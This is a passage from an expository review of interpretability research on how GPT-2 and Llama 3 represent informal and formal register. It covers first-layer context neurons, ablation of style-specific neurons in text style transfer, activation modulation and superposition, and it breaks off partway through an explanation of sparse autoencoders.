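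Informal neurons would reveal little about language models in general if they appeared in only one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons (roughly 370 to 1,840 in a model the size of GPT-2 Small) had a consistent counterpart in the other models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, but the percentage covers neurons of every kind, so it doesn't show how often context neurons recur. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also used five GPT-2 models, reports that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80% remain universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

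### How GPT-2 summarises a passage

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) identifies hundreds of context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small using the model's weights and a single calibration text. The method does not require first collecting the neurons' activations on a large body of text.

Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in Pythia's middle layers. Pythia could not have any in its first layer, because each layer's attention and feed-forward parts work in parallel, so first-layer neurons receive information only about the current token. In GPT-2, each layer's attention runs before its feed-forward part, so even a first-layer neuron can use information from earlier in the passage.

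The first layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads. Each head gives a weight to the current token and every token before it, and these weights add up to 1. The head extracts some information from each token, takes the weighted average, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Gibson shows that the weight on token i is approximately:

weightᵢ = pᵢ × c(xᵢ) / D

D = Σⱼ pⱼ × c(xⱼ)

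The value of pᵢ depends on the token's position, and c(xᵢ) depends on which token it is. Dividing by D, the softmax denominator, makes the weights add up to 1. Separating position from content this way is an approximation, but it typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to different tokens.

The denominator, D, depends on every token in the passage, so the effect of "gonna" on a neuron depends partly on all the words around it. If D were the same for every passage, a token's effect would vary only with its position.

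D is fairly stable for heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. These heads spread their attention over many tokens, with weights that decline slowly with distance and depend only weakly on each token's identity. Since the position weights pⱼ add up to 1, D is an average of c over the passage, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few.

Gibson quantifies this by treating the tokens as independent random draws, which makes the typical variation in D proportional to √(Σpᵢ²). This square root is √(200 × 0.005²), or about 0.07, when 200 tokens have equal weights, and √(5 × 0.2²), or about 0.45, when only five do. A head that attends to only a few nearby words therefore has a much less stable denominator.

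The denominators are only moderately stable on real text, which is less uniform than random draws. They vary most in heads 0, 6 and 8, because these heads emphasize very common words such as "the" and "of", which are much more frequent in some texts than in others. Computer code produces outliers in heads 6 and 8.

Gibson took the denominators from one calibration text with an average share of common words and used them for all other texts. It is then possible to calculate a fixed contribution from each token in the vocabulary to each neuron. The combined input from the six heads to neuron j is approximately:

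contextual input to neuron j ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ × contribution[j, xᵢ]

A token's contribution is large if the heads attend strongly to it and the information they extract from it points in the same direction as the neuron's input weights. The contribution is negative if that information points the opposite way. To keep the contributions fixed, Gibson assumes that the current token is "the" and is halfway through GPT-2's 1,024-token window.

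### A casual sentence, token by token

Consider a neuron that receives positive contributions from casual words, and the unfinished sentence "yeah my folks are gonna love the". The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| | yeah | my | folks | are | gonna | love | the | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Position weight | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
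| Contribution | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | |
| Weight × contribution | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0 | 3.46 |

The contextual input at "the" is 3.46, although "the" contributes nothing. If the contributions in "yes my parents will surely love the" are 1, 1, −1, 0, −2, 2 and 0, the same position weights give a total of only 0.13. The current token is the same in both sentences, so the difference comes entirely from the words before it.

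The neuron's activation depends on this total and on input from the current token and the other six heads, so a passage can have a positive contextual input and still barely activate the neuron.

In a long passage, a single casual word has little influence. If the six heads spread their attention equally over 200 tokens, one "gonna" with a contribution of 9 adds only 0.045, while twenty casual words with an average contribution of 7 add 0.7. The total therefore reflects how often casual words occur, which fits Biber and Conrad's view that registers differ mainly in the frequency of their features. Gibson compares the calculation to naive Bayes classification, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence.

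Word order has almost no effect on the total. Swapping "yeah" and "gonna" in the example lowers it from 3.46 to 3.43. Casual words in random order would have nearly the same effect as a casual sentence, and so would a court judgment that quoted enough casual words.

A token's contribution also stays the same whatever the token means in context. A neuron gets the same input from "fire" in a film review as in a report of a burning building, so only the other words in the passage can indicate whether the slang or the literal sense is more likely. For example, the token "cant" makes one of the 50 largest contributions to neuron 90, where the other top tokens come mostly from fantasy role-playing games. This is probably because "cant" begins "cantrip", a word for a minor spell. The "cant" in "why cant I log in" will therefore also slightly raise the neuron's input.

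### How accurate the approximation is

For each context neuron, Gibson compared the formula's values with the real combined input from the six heads on 1,000 web texts. Across neurons, the median correlation was 0.9485. The median share of unexplained variance was 0.1426, so the formula typically accounted for about 86% of the variation between texts.

A correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained if the predictions had the right average and scale. The larger figure suggests that the formula's predictions are often somewhat too high or too low, although the two medians may come from different neurons. Gibson observed a small systematic bias in some cases and has no explanation for it.

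The formula can make larger errors on texts with an unusual share of common words. When Gibson tested it on the Bible, it consistently underestimated the contextual input to neuron 1710, which activates on religious texts. It worked well for an astronomy neuron, where both test texts had a typical share of common words. Casual conversation might also have an unusual share. If so, a chat transcript would be a better calibration text for studying informal neurons, just as Gibson suggests using a program as the calibration text for code.

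These figures apply only to the input from the six heads. They show that a neuron receives roughly the input the formula predicts, but they don't show that its label is accurate.

### Neuron 704 and American English

Gibson's main example is neuron 704, which fires on Commonwealth English rather than American English. Tokens with large positive contributions include "colour", "favour", "programme", "London", "NHS" and "whilst". Those with large negative contributions include "color", "favor", "program", "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball". The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it by looking for activations there.

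The tokens on the American side also include "mom" and "folks", which are casual as well as American, and "gotten", which is standard in American English but more common in conversation than in formal writing. Neuron 704 therefore mixes dialect with a little informality.

This affects the neuron even when the dialect stays the same. "Folks" is among the 50 tokens with the most negative contributions and "parents" is not, so replacing "parents" with "folks" in an American text must lower the contextual input. Replacing "mother" with "mom" must lower it too. In a comparison of formal and casual American writing, neuron 704 might look like a weak detector of formality, even if it mainly separates the two dialects.

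The tokens also mix spellings with the names of places, institutions and sports. "Colour" is evidence that the writer uses Commonwealth spelling, but "London" may only show that the passage is about London. An American newspaper's report on the British health service would contain both "NHS" and "color". Gibson labels the neuron "Commonwealth vs American English", while the language model that labelled most of the neurons called the same list of positive tokens "UK Culture and Governance". As with neuron 818, the available descriptions differ on whether the neuron responds to how people write or what they write about.

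### Neurons with informal vocabulary

Gibson published labels and token lists for more than 100 first-layer neurons. Most correspond to topics such as medicine, elections or video games. However, four have lists with a substantial number of informal words (760, 2576, 786 and 65), and another two mix online vocabulary with some slang or profanity (2117 and 880). The tokens below are a selection from the 50 largest contributions to each:

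| Neuron | Label | Informal or online tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | Informal Language and Expressions | "'t", "'ll", "kinda", "weird", "anyway", "shit" | "useless", "nicely", "Perfect", "noticeable" |
| 2576 | Casual Conversation | "Yeah", "guys", "Basically", "Honestly", "everybody" | "laughs", "backstage", "mentality", "Fans" |
| 786 | Narrative and Conversational Elements | "gonna", "guys", "weird", "Oh", "shit" | "said", "told", "suddenly", "Jack", "Steve" |
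| 65 | Sports Fandom | "gonna", "legit", "Yeah", "Hey", "fuck" | "quarterback", "coach", "ESPN", "Stadium" |
| 2117 | Pop Culture and Media | "shit", "fucking", "cute", "Reddit" | "movie", "Netflix", "Batman", "podcast" |
| 880 | Online Platforms and Marketing | "legit", "chat", "tweet", "forum" | "Bitcoin", "advertising", "marketing", "copyright" |

Neuron 880 seems to respond mainly to the internet as a subject. Many of the words it responds to would also appear in a formal report on online advertising. Neurons 65 and 2117 respond both to casual words and to sport and entertainment, which people often discuss casually.

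The lists for the other three neurons each suggest a genre. The words "useless", "nicely" and "noticeable" would be common in product reviews. "Laughs", "backstage" and "mentality" suggest interviews with athletes and performers, where a transcript might include "(laughs)". The list for neuron 786 contains names, "said" and "suddenly", which are typical of storytelling. If these guesses are right, each neuron responds to one setting in which people write or speak casually, rather than to informal register as a whole.

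The most striking words in a list may have the least effect because they are rare. In an example with invented numbers, "'t", the end of words such as "don't", has a contribution of 6 to neuron 760 and makes up 1% of a text, while "kinda" has a contribution of 9 but makes up only 0.02%. With equal position weights, "'t" adds 0.06 to the total and "kinda" adds 0.0018. Neuron 760 may therefore depend more on contractions and on "You", which is also in its list, than on the slang that makes its label seem obvious. Contractions and direct address would still be useful evidence of register, since they are common in conversation and can occur with any topic.

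Formal writing, like casual writing, is divided among neurons for different genres. Neuron 1651, labeled "Official Statements and Reports", is associated with the words "According", "stated", "spokesman", "Professor" and "concluded". Neurons 734 and 2361 are associated with similar words from news reporting. Neuron 2282 is associated with the language of statutes, such as "pursuant", "hereby" and "thereof", and neuron 2533 with older literary words, such as "upon", "seldom" and "hath".

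Gibson's published entries for the informal neurons don't include the tokens with negative contributions. If "pursuant" and "hereby" had the most negative contributions to neuron 760, that would suggest a scale from casual to formal, like the dialect scale of neuron 704.

### Testing the informal neurons with matched words

Because each word's contribution to a neuron is fixed, a researcher could test for register by comparing words with similar meanings. A neuron that tracks informal register should receive a larger contribution from "kids" than from "children", and from "weird" than from "strange". Topic would not easily explain these differences, because the two words in each pair can refer to the same thing.

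The published lists allow a partial test of neuron 786. They include "kids", "guy", "weird" and "everybody" but not "children", "man", "strange" or "everyone", so the casual word in each pair contributes more. For neuron 65, the lists include "guy" and "kid" but not "man" or "child", so its informal side is not simply about sport either.

This is modest evidence that the neurons respond to casual wording as well as subject matter. A systematic test would use hundreds of pairs and measure the contribution of every word, not just the top 50. Words such as "kids" and "guy" may contribute more because they are common in dialogue, so genre remains a possible explanation.

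Neuron 786 would probably be unreliable on news reports. Its tokens include "said" and "told", which are also in the list for neuron 2361, the news-reporting neuron. These words are so common in news that they could raise the contextual input to neuron 786 even when the prose is formal. A test of this neuron should include casual messages without a story, news reports with many quotations, and formal narratives.

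The labels need similar caution. Gibson gave the language model DeepSeek R1 the token lists, without the passages the tokens came from, and asked it to name each neuron's topic. Gibson told it to be strict in rejecting unclear neurons, "but not too strict", and to record tokens that seemed out of place as "leniencies".

A labelling procedure that asks for a neuron's topic can easily miss register. For neuron 65, DeepSeek R1 chose sports fandom as the topic and listed profanity and social-media references as exceptions. For neuron 2421, it chose "Societal Debate" and made exceptions for conversational words such as "But" and "So", although the list also has "folks", "everybody" and "nobody". These words could instead be evidence of a casual style.

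The list may also leave out some neurons for slang. Gibson excluded several neurons that seemed to encode offensive stereotypes, and DeepSeek R1 was instructed to omit any that seemed inappropriate. Much slang is insulting or sexual, so these exclusions could remove slang neurons more often than neurons for medicine or law.

### From GPT-2 to newer models

Gibson did not ablate or steer any of these neurons, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 uses them to predict casual continuations. Later layers could combine the informal neurons. For example, neurons 65, 760, 786 and 2117 all have "shit" in their lists but differ in topic or genre. If a later neuron added up their activations, casual wording would increase all four, while sport or film would increase only one or two. That neuron might track informal register better than any of its inputs, but finding it would require analysing the deeper layers.

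The formula does not extend easily to later layers. In the first layer, the information a head extracts from "fire" depends only on that token and its position. In later layers, the vector at "fire" already contains information from earlier words, so the word's contribution is no longer fixed.

Position and content are harder to separate in newer models. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the vector for each token, which allows Gibson to separate the two. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 instead use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the vectors that determine attention. The weight on a token then no longer splits neatly into a number for its position and a number for the word. For example, a head might give more weight to "gonna" than to "the" at one distance but less at another. To find informal neurons in these models, researchers have so far relied on measuring activations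 on formal and informal text.

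## Switching off formal and informal neurons in Llama 3

Gibson found GPT-2 neurons with informal vocabularies but did not test whether the model uses them. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, ran such a test on Llama 3 8B. They chose one set of neurons that were highly active only on formal text and another only on informal text, then switched each set off while the model rewrote sentences. The output became less formal without the formal neurons and more formal without the informal ones. We would expect both results if the neurons carry information about register, but the changes were small.

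The task was text style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. The prompt contained the sentence, its original and desired styles, and an instruction to output only the rewritten version, with no examples. An automatic classifier labelled each output as formal or informal, and style accuracy is the share of outputs with the desired label. With no neurons switched off, Llama's accuracy was 80.00% when rewriting informal sentences as formal, but only 11.20% when rewriting formal sentences as informal.

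### How formal the formal text is

The sentences came from GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus), which Rao and Tetreault released in 2018. It pairs informal sentences from the question site Yahoo Answers with formal versions written by human annotators. Lai and colleagues list about 52,000 items for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

Because each pair has roughly the same meaning, a neuron that responds to a topic should be about equally active on both sides. Comparing these pairs is therefore a better way to study register than comparing Hacker News with court opinions.

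However, GYAFC's formal sentences aren't very formal. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels. Informal text has slang, emojis or spelling errors. Casual text is relaxed but grammatically clean, as in "Hey, I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird." Formal text is more detached, as in "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." GPT-4o applied these definitions to 1,000 of GYAFC's formal sentences and classed only 98 as formal. A conventional classifier had accepted 91.1% of all the formal sentences as formal.

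The strict definition is based on hedging, abstract nouns and passive constructions, which many sentences lack in any register, so 9.8% is probably too low. But human raters had also given GYAFC's formal versions an average of only 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' instructions. People who rewrite an informal sentence tend to remove its most obvious informal features and leave the rest unchanged.

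The comparison is therefore largely between careless and tidy versions of the same sentence. A neuron that responds to "r" in place of "are", or to a sentence that begins with a lowercase letter, could easily be included in the informal set. Spelling could explain what looks like a response to register, as it could for neuron 818.

### Choosing the neurons

Lai and colleagues chose the two sets from Llama's 458,752 neurons in four steps:

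1. Run the formal text and the informal text through the model separately, and record the activations.
2. For each style, discard neurons whose activation is not above zero, and rank the rest from highest to lowest.
3. Keep the top k neurons in each ranking. The researchers tried multiples of 500 from 500 to 10,000 and used validation data to choose among them.
4. Remove every neuron that is on both lists.

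If T(informal) and T(formal) are the two lists from step 3, the final sets are:

informal-only neurons = T(informal) \ T(formal)

formal-only neurons = T(formal) \ T(informal)

The backslash means "the members of the first set that are not in the second". The example below has ten neurons with invented average activations, and k is 4:

| Neuron | Informal text | Formal text | In informal top 4 | In formal top 4 | Result |
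|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.8 | yes | yes | removed |
| B | 7.5 | 7.9 | yes | yes | removed |
| C | 6.0 | 1.0 | yes | no | informal-only |
| D | 1.2 | 5.8 | no | yes | formal-only |
| E | 4.1 | 3.9 | yes | no | informal-only |
| F | 3.8 | 4.0 | no | yes | formal-only |
| G | 2.5 | 0.1 | no | no | not selected |
| H | 0.2 | 2.6 | no | no | not selected |
| I | 1.0 | 1.1 | no | no | not selected |
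| J | −5.0 | 0.3 | no | no | not selected |

The subtraction removes A and B, which are highly active on all text, and keeps C and D, which clearly distinguish the styles. It also keeps E and F, whose activations barely differ between styles but fall on either side of the cut-off. The method misses G because its activations are too small, even though it is 25 times as active on informal text as on formal text. It also misses J, whose activation on informal text is large but negative, which is possible for neurons in Llama.

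The final sets also depend on k. With k = 5, E and F are on both lists and drop out, leaving only C and D. With k = 6, G and H join them. With k = 7, D is on both lists, so the method discards it, even though D is almost five times as active on formal text. Being in one of the final sets therefore doesn't guarantee a strong preference for that style.

### Overlap between the styles

Lai and colleagues added the subtraction because an earlier method had assigned many of the same neurons to both styles. Tang, Luo and colleagues designed that method in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) to find neurons for particular languages. It first measures how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language. For two styles, with firing rates p₁ and p₂, the rest of the calculation is:

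q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), q₂ = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

entropy = −q₁ log₂ q₁ − q₂ log₂ q₂

Entropy is 1 if the neuron fires equally often on both styles and 0 if it fires on only one. A neuron that fires on 60% of informal tokens and 5% of formal ones has an entropy of about 0.39. If it fired on 50% of formal tokens instead, its entropy would be about 0.99. The method keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy and assigns each one to every language in which it fires often enough, so a neuron can belong to more than one language.

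The overlap between the Chinese and English neurons was about 25%. When Lai and colleagues applied the method to text by Democrats and Republicans, the overlap was nearly 95%. Two kinds of English share most of their vocabulary and grammar, whereas two languages use different words and sometimes different scripts. Switching off neurons that are nearly all common to both styles will mostly affect what the styles have in common.

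Removing the overlap raised accuracy from 74.00% to 79.40% for informal to formal, and from 12.20% to 13.63% for formal to informal. The 79.40% is still slightly below the 80.00% that Llama achieved with all its neurons on. Across six kinds of style, removing the overlap helped in 11 of the 12 directions the researchers tested. The exception was rewriting Democratic text as Republican, where accuracy fell from 40.90% to 37.51%.

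### Where the neurons are

Most of the selected neurons were in the last few layers, especially the final one. Lai and colleagues conclude that these layers are mainly responsible for choosing words in a particular style.

The selection method could produce this pattern by itself. It ranks raw activations from all layers together, so if activations are generally larger in the last layers, most of the selected neurons will come from those layers for any pair of texts. Ranking neurons within each layer, or dividing each activation by its layer's typical value, would help rule this out.

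The researchers also compared the next-token probabilities implied by each layer with those of the final layer, for a single rewritten sentence about a film. The largest changes came in the last five layers, but this was also true of the sentence's first word, "The", which has no particular style. Late layers refine predictions for any word, so a late change is weak evidence that a layer deals with style.

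### What happened when the neurons were off

The source style is the original sentence's style, and the target style is the style the model should write in. Lai and colleagues ablated each set by fixing its activations at zero. They measured fluency by the output's perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so it is lower when GPT-2 predicts the text better.

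| Neurons off | Informal to formal: accuracy (%) | Informal to formal: perplexity | Formal to informal: accuracy (%) | Formal to informal: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80.00 | 92.53 | 11.20 | 87.69 |
| Source style | 80.53 | 104.17 | 13.63 | 96.83 |
| Target style | 76.25 | 113.14 | 8.51 | 106.23 |
| Both | 78.42 | 108.22 | 9.27 | 100.79 |

Switching off the source-style neurons improved accuracy in both directions, and switching off the target-style neurons reduced it. The informal-only neurons are the source set in one direction and the target set in the other, so it helps to regroup the results by set. Since the classifier has only two labels, an accuracy of 11.20% for formal to informal means that it labelled the other 88.80% of outputs formal:

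| Neurons off | Outputs labelled formal, from informal input (%) | Outputs labelled formal, from formal input (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80.00 | 88.80 |
| Informal-only | 80.53 | 91.49 |
| Formal-only | 76.25 | 86.37 |

All four changes are in the predicted direction, which general damage to the model would not easily explain. If damage garbled the text and the classifier labelled garbled text informal, switching off either set should have made the output less formal. If damage made the model copy its input more often, the output should have become less formal for informal input and more formal for formal input, whichever set was off. Each explanation fits only some of the four changes.

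The rise in perplexity also seems to reflect more than general damage, because switching off both sets raised it less than switching off the target set alone, despite affecting more neurons. Lai and colleagues suggest that switching off one style's neurons makes the model string together words from the other style. Switching off both sets may partly restore the balance.

Switching off the neurons could have had the opposite effect from the one predicted. In *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), ablating neurons that were highly active on literary text improved the model's prose by the study's measure of style. One proposed explanation is that some of these neurons detect literary features and help the model avoid them.

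### How strong the ablation evidence is

The changes are small. If each direction has 500 test sentences, the 0.53-point gain is about three sentences, and the other three changes are 12 to 19 sentences each. With 500 sentences, the standard error is about 1.8 points for accuracies near 80% and 1.4 points near 11%, so each of the three larger changes is roughly two standard errors. Comparing the same sentences before and after ablation would be more precise, but Lai and colleagues report only the totals.

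Switching off neurons for politeness moved accuracy in the same directions as for formality, and most of the changes were larger, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Switching off source-style neurons raised accuracy from 79.50% to 80.06% for impolite-to-polite transfer and from 14.80% to 19.37% for polite-to-impolite. Switching off target-style neurons lowered accuracy to 65.50% and 9.27%, respectively.

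One of the formality results is also inconsistent. With the overlap removed and the source-style neurons switched off, informal-to-formal accuracy is 80.53% in the main ablation but 79.40% in the test of overlap. The unmodified model's accuracy is 80.00%, between the two, so it is uncertain whether switching these neurons off raises or lowers accuracy. Formal-to-informal accuracy is 13.63% in both tests.

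Lai and colleagues do not explain the difference. The figures "without" overlap removal are identical to those for Tang and colleagues' method, so the two tests may have selected neurons differently. The tests may also have used different samples. An accuracy of 79.40% is exactly 397 sentences out of 500, but 80.53% of 500 is not a whole number, so that figure must be an average or come from a different total.

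The most important evidence missing from the main text and seven appendices is a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The nearest comparison is with three earlier methods of selecting neurons, all of which lowered informal-to-formal accuracy, to between 73.85% and 76.00%. This suggests that the choice of neurons matters, but the methods may have selected different numbers of them.

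A good control would repeat the test on many random sets of neurons from the same layers with similar activations. If few of these sets changed the output as much as the informal-only neurons did, the effect would probably be specific to those neurons. A second control would randomly split the informal text into two halves and apply the same selection procedure to them. The procedure would still find some neurons "specific" to each half because of small differences near the cut-off. Comparing their number and effects with those of the style neurons would show how much of the result is noise.

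Even with these controls, the ablation would not show whether the neurons help the model read a sentence in one style or rewrite it in the other. If informal neurons are switched off during both the prompt and the output, this could affect how Llama interprets "my exams r not over yet" as well as which words it produces. Switching them off only after the model has read the prompt would separate the two effects.

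### Repairing fluency with contrastive decoding

Ablation made the text less predictable in every case, so Lai and colleagues also changed how the model chooses each word. They adapted DoLa, a method that Chuang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024 to make models more factual. DoLa is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing two sets of probabilities. Here, one set comes from the final layer and the other from an earlier layer, whose state the model converts into next-token probabilities as if it were the last. Each token's score is:

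score = log(p_final / p_earlier)

A cut-off first removes tokens with a low probability in the final layer. The model then converts the remaining tokens' scores back into probabilities by dividing each token's ratio, p_final / p_earlier, by the sum of the ratios.

In the following example, the numbers are invented and the text so far is "My exams are not yet":

| Token | p_earlier | p_final | Ratio | New probability |
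|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "finished" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.64 |
| "concluded" | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 | 0.36 |
| "thus" | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 (below cut-off) |

"Concluded" has the highest probability in the final layer, but the last layers have doubled the probability of "finished", so "finished" ranks first. Without the cut-off, "thus" would rank first by a wide margin, because its tiny probability has grown a hundredfold.

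Chuang and colleagues compare the final layer with much earlier ones. Lai and colleagues instead consider only four late layers, because they found most of the style neurons there. At each step, they use whichever of the four layers gives probabilities that differ most from the final layer's.

They reason that a word with a steady probability across layers is usually a neutral one that should be kept, while a sudden late rise may be a side effect of the ablation. But the formula gives higher scores to words whose probability rises late: the ratio is 1 if the probability stays the same and 3 if it triples. If the ablation had raised the probability of "concluded" only in the last layer, contrastive decoding would have made the word even more likely. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why fluency should improve.

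With both the ablation and contrastive decoding, output was slightly more fluent than the unmodified model's, with a perplexity of 90.79 for informal to formal and 81.46 for formal to informal. Accuracy rose by 0.80 points to 80.80% for informal to formal and by 3.20 points to 14.40% for formal to informal, gains of about four and 16 sentences.

These figures combine the ablation with contrastive decoding, and the researchers didn't test contrastive decoding alone on formality. On toxicity and authorship, it slightly reduced accuracy unless the source-style neurons were also switched off. The decoding method clearly matters for formality, since informal-to-formal accuracy ranged from 78.14% to 80.80% across the four alternative decoding methods they tried with the ablation. That 2.66-point spread is much larger than the 0.53-point difference from the ablation itself.

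The full method had a larger effect on Llama 3 70B. Accuracy rose from 81.45% to 83.83% for informal to formal, and from 11.73% to 16.27% for formal to informal. This makes it less likely that the gains on the smaller model were due to chance. But Lai and colleagues did not report the ablation separately for the 70B model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from switching off neurons.

### Shifting units instead of switching them off

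Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer*, argue that switching neurons off can remove content along with style. Their method moves units towards their usual values in the target style. For each unit in the last layer of Llama 3 8B, they calculated:

importance = |Δa × G|

Here Δa is the difference in a unit's activation between the two styles, and G measures how sensitive the unit is during the rewriting task. The researchers kept the top 10% of units and added 5 × Δa to each one as the model wrote. About a quarter of the style units also responded to changes in content, so the researchers made an adjustment for those.

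The units Kong and colleagues changed are probably individual numbers in the residual stream, not neurons in the usual sense. The top 10% came to 409 units, which matches 10% of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream for each token. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, so 10% of those would be about 1,433.

Kong and colleagues' method reached 92.60% for informal to formal and 28.00% for formal to informal. The comparison that makes it look far better than ablation isn't fair, because they copied the figures for unmodified Llama and for ablation from the earlier study but tested their own method with a different classifier and a cleaned set of sentences. Their results for another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, appear to use the same test before and after applying the method. Formal-to-informal accuracy rose from 39.2% to 45.0%, while informal-to-formal accuracy stayed at 99.0%.

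One example begins with the formal sentence "Doing that does seem rather feminine." Unmodified Llama produced "That seems like something a girl would do", and the modified model produced "That seems kinda girly." The second is more obviously casual, mainly because of "kinda" and "girly". Changing the last layer affects the scores for next tokens almost directly, so the method may just make a few casual words more likely.

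The same could be true of the neurons that Lai and colleagues found in the final layer. Elhage and colleagues' check of a neuron's output weights would be useful for these neurons because no later layer can change the result. If the informal-only neurons mostly make words such as "gonna" and "kinda" more likely, they control vocabulary. If the words they make more likely depend on which other neurons are active, the output weights alone won't show this, and testing longer passages would be more informative.

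Other components may control the neurons. *Steering at the Source* identifies just three attention heads that control persona and style, and the neurons could be passing on a signal from heads like these. In that case, switching off the neurons would change the output without showing where the model first represents register.

### Why informal writing is harder for Llama

When Llama was supposed to make formal sentences informal with its formal-only neurons off, the classifier still labelled 86.37% of its outputs formal. Either these neurons are a small part of what makes the output formal, or the difficulty in making it informal has another cause.

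Lai and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between directions. One is that the training text contains mostly polite, neutral and formal language, with too little of the opposite styles. The other is that language models tend to give safer responses, possibly because of safety training. Training that discourages insults and profanity could also discourage the casual language that often occurs with them, even though casual writing is usually safe. Wu and Sun suspected a similar effect on the topics of GPT-4o's slang.

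If safety training were the main cause, the difference in accuracy between directions might be largest for toxic language. Unmodified Llama's accuracy was 47.67% for toxic to neutral and 29.04% for neutral to toxic, a difference of about 19 points. For formality, the difference was 69 points. But in Kong and colleagues' results for unmodified Qwen, the differences were almost equal, at 59 points for toxicity and 60 for formality. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each kind of style has its own classifier.

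Testing a model before and after safety training would be more direct. If the earlier version is just as bad at writing informally, safety training is not the main cause. Models without further training often follow instructions poorly, so the researcher could instead measure the probability they assign to informal and formal versions of the same sentence.

Copying is another possible cause. Llama left 34% of polite sentences unchanged when it was supposed to make them impolite. Copying formal sentences in the same way would lower formal-to-informal accuracy. Copying informal sentences would also fail to change their style, but they often have errors that a model is likely to correct anyway.

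This points to a problem with the labels. If correcting a sentence is often enough to make it count as formal, Llama can succeed at turning informal text formal without writing formal prose. For an informal sentence about exams, its answer began "I don't know and my exams are not over yet." The spelling and capitals are now standard, but Yu and colleagues' definition would still class this as casual because of the contraction "don't." When Llama is turning formal text informal, a neat but casual sentence may fail because the classifier associates informality with careless spelling.

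Under the stricter definition, making text formal can be harder than making it informal. Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano on GYAFC and found an F1 score of 0.06 for informal to formal. When they trained it on their own three-level dataset, it scored 0.88. This doesn't contradict Llama's 80.00%, since they used a different model with additional training, but it shows how much the apparent difficulty depends on what counts as formal.

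GYAFC may also be too simple a test of style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) treats formality in GYAFC's entertainment and music sentences as a single coarse attribute, in contrast to authorship. There, steering the model's activations worked better than prompting, and TinyStyler, a model trained for style transfer, scored highest on all three measures of style. Several different methods can therefore change formality as GYAFC defines it. A researcher could test whether the Llama neurons track anything broader by switching them off while the model writes correctly spelled casual messages and carelessly spelled formal ones.

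## What a feature responds to and what it makes the model say

When Lai and colleagues switched off whole sets of neurons, Llama's formality changed by only a few percentage points, possibly because Llama spreads register across many neurons. Researchers who suspect this use sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the model's internal state. Some of the resulting features have labels that mention informal language. Such a label usually describes the text that activates the feature, and the feature's effect on what the model writes can be quite different.

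### Superposition in four neurons

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents each property of a text with its own combination of neurons. This can work because most properties are absent from most text. For example, few passages are about both tax law and football, so the two topics' patterns rarely get mixed up.

Suppose that four neurons have to represent five properties: four topics and casual style. Each topic raises two of the neurons by 3, and casual style raises neurons 1 and 2 by 1 (all numbers are invented):

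| Passage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Casual, sport | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Formal, sport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual, law | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Formal, law | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Casual, travel | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Formal, travel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Casual, food | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Formal, food | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

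Neuron 1 is more active on formal writing about sport than on casual writing about law, so no cut-off on it separates the two styles. Neuron 2 has the same problem, and neurons 3 and 4 don't respond to style at all. But this sum separates the styles perfectly:

weighted sum = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3 − neuron 4

Neurons 3 and 4 are useful because subtracting them cancels the effect of the topic. A search for neurons that individually represent informality would have discarded both.

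With this arrangement, the network could not distinguish a formal passage about both sport and law from one about both travel and food, because either would raise every neuron to 3. This interference does little harm if such mixtures are rare.

The weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 define a direction in the space of the four activations. Directions matter even more in the residual stream. Each neuron has its own activation function, which makes a network somewhat more likely to align properties with individual neurons. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no such function, so Elhage and colleagues expect more superposition there.

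Researchers tried to reduce superposition by training models with a different activation function. The share of neurons that people could quickly interpret rose from 35% to 60%, but there were signs that the change had hidden other properties. This method doesn't help with existing models such as Llama and Gemma, where researchers have to extract the directions after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

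A probe can find suitable weights if a researcher has text labelled as casual or formal. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild the model's internal state, often the residual stream at one layer, from a small number of features. Its encoder first calculates an activation for each feature:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

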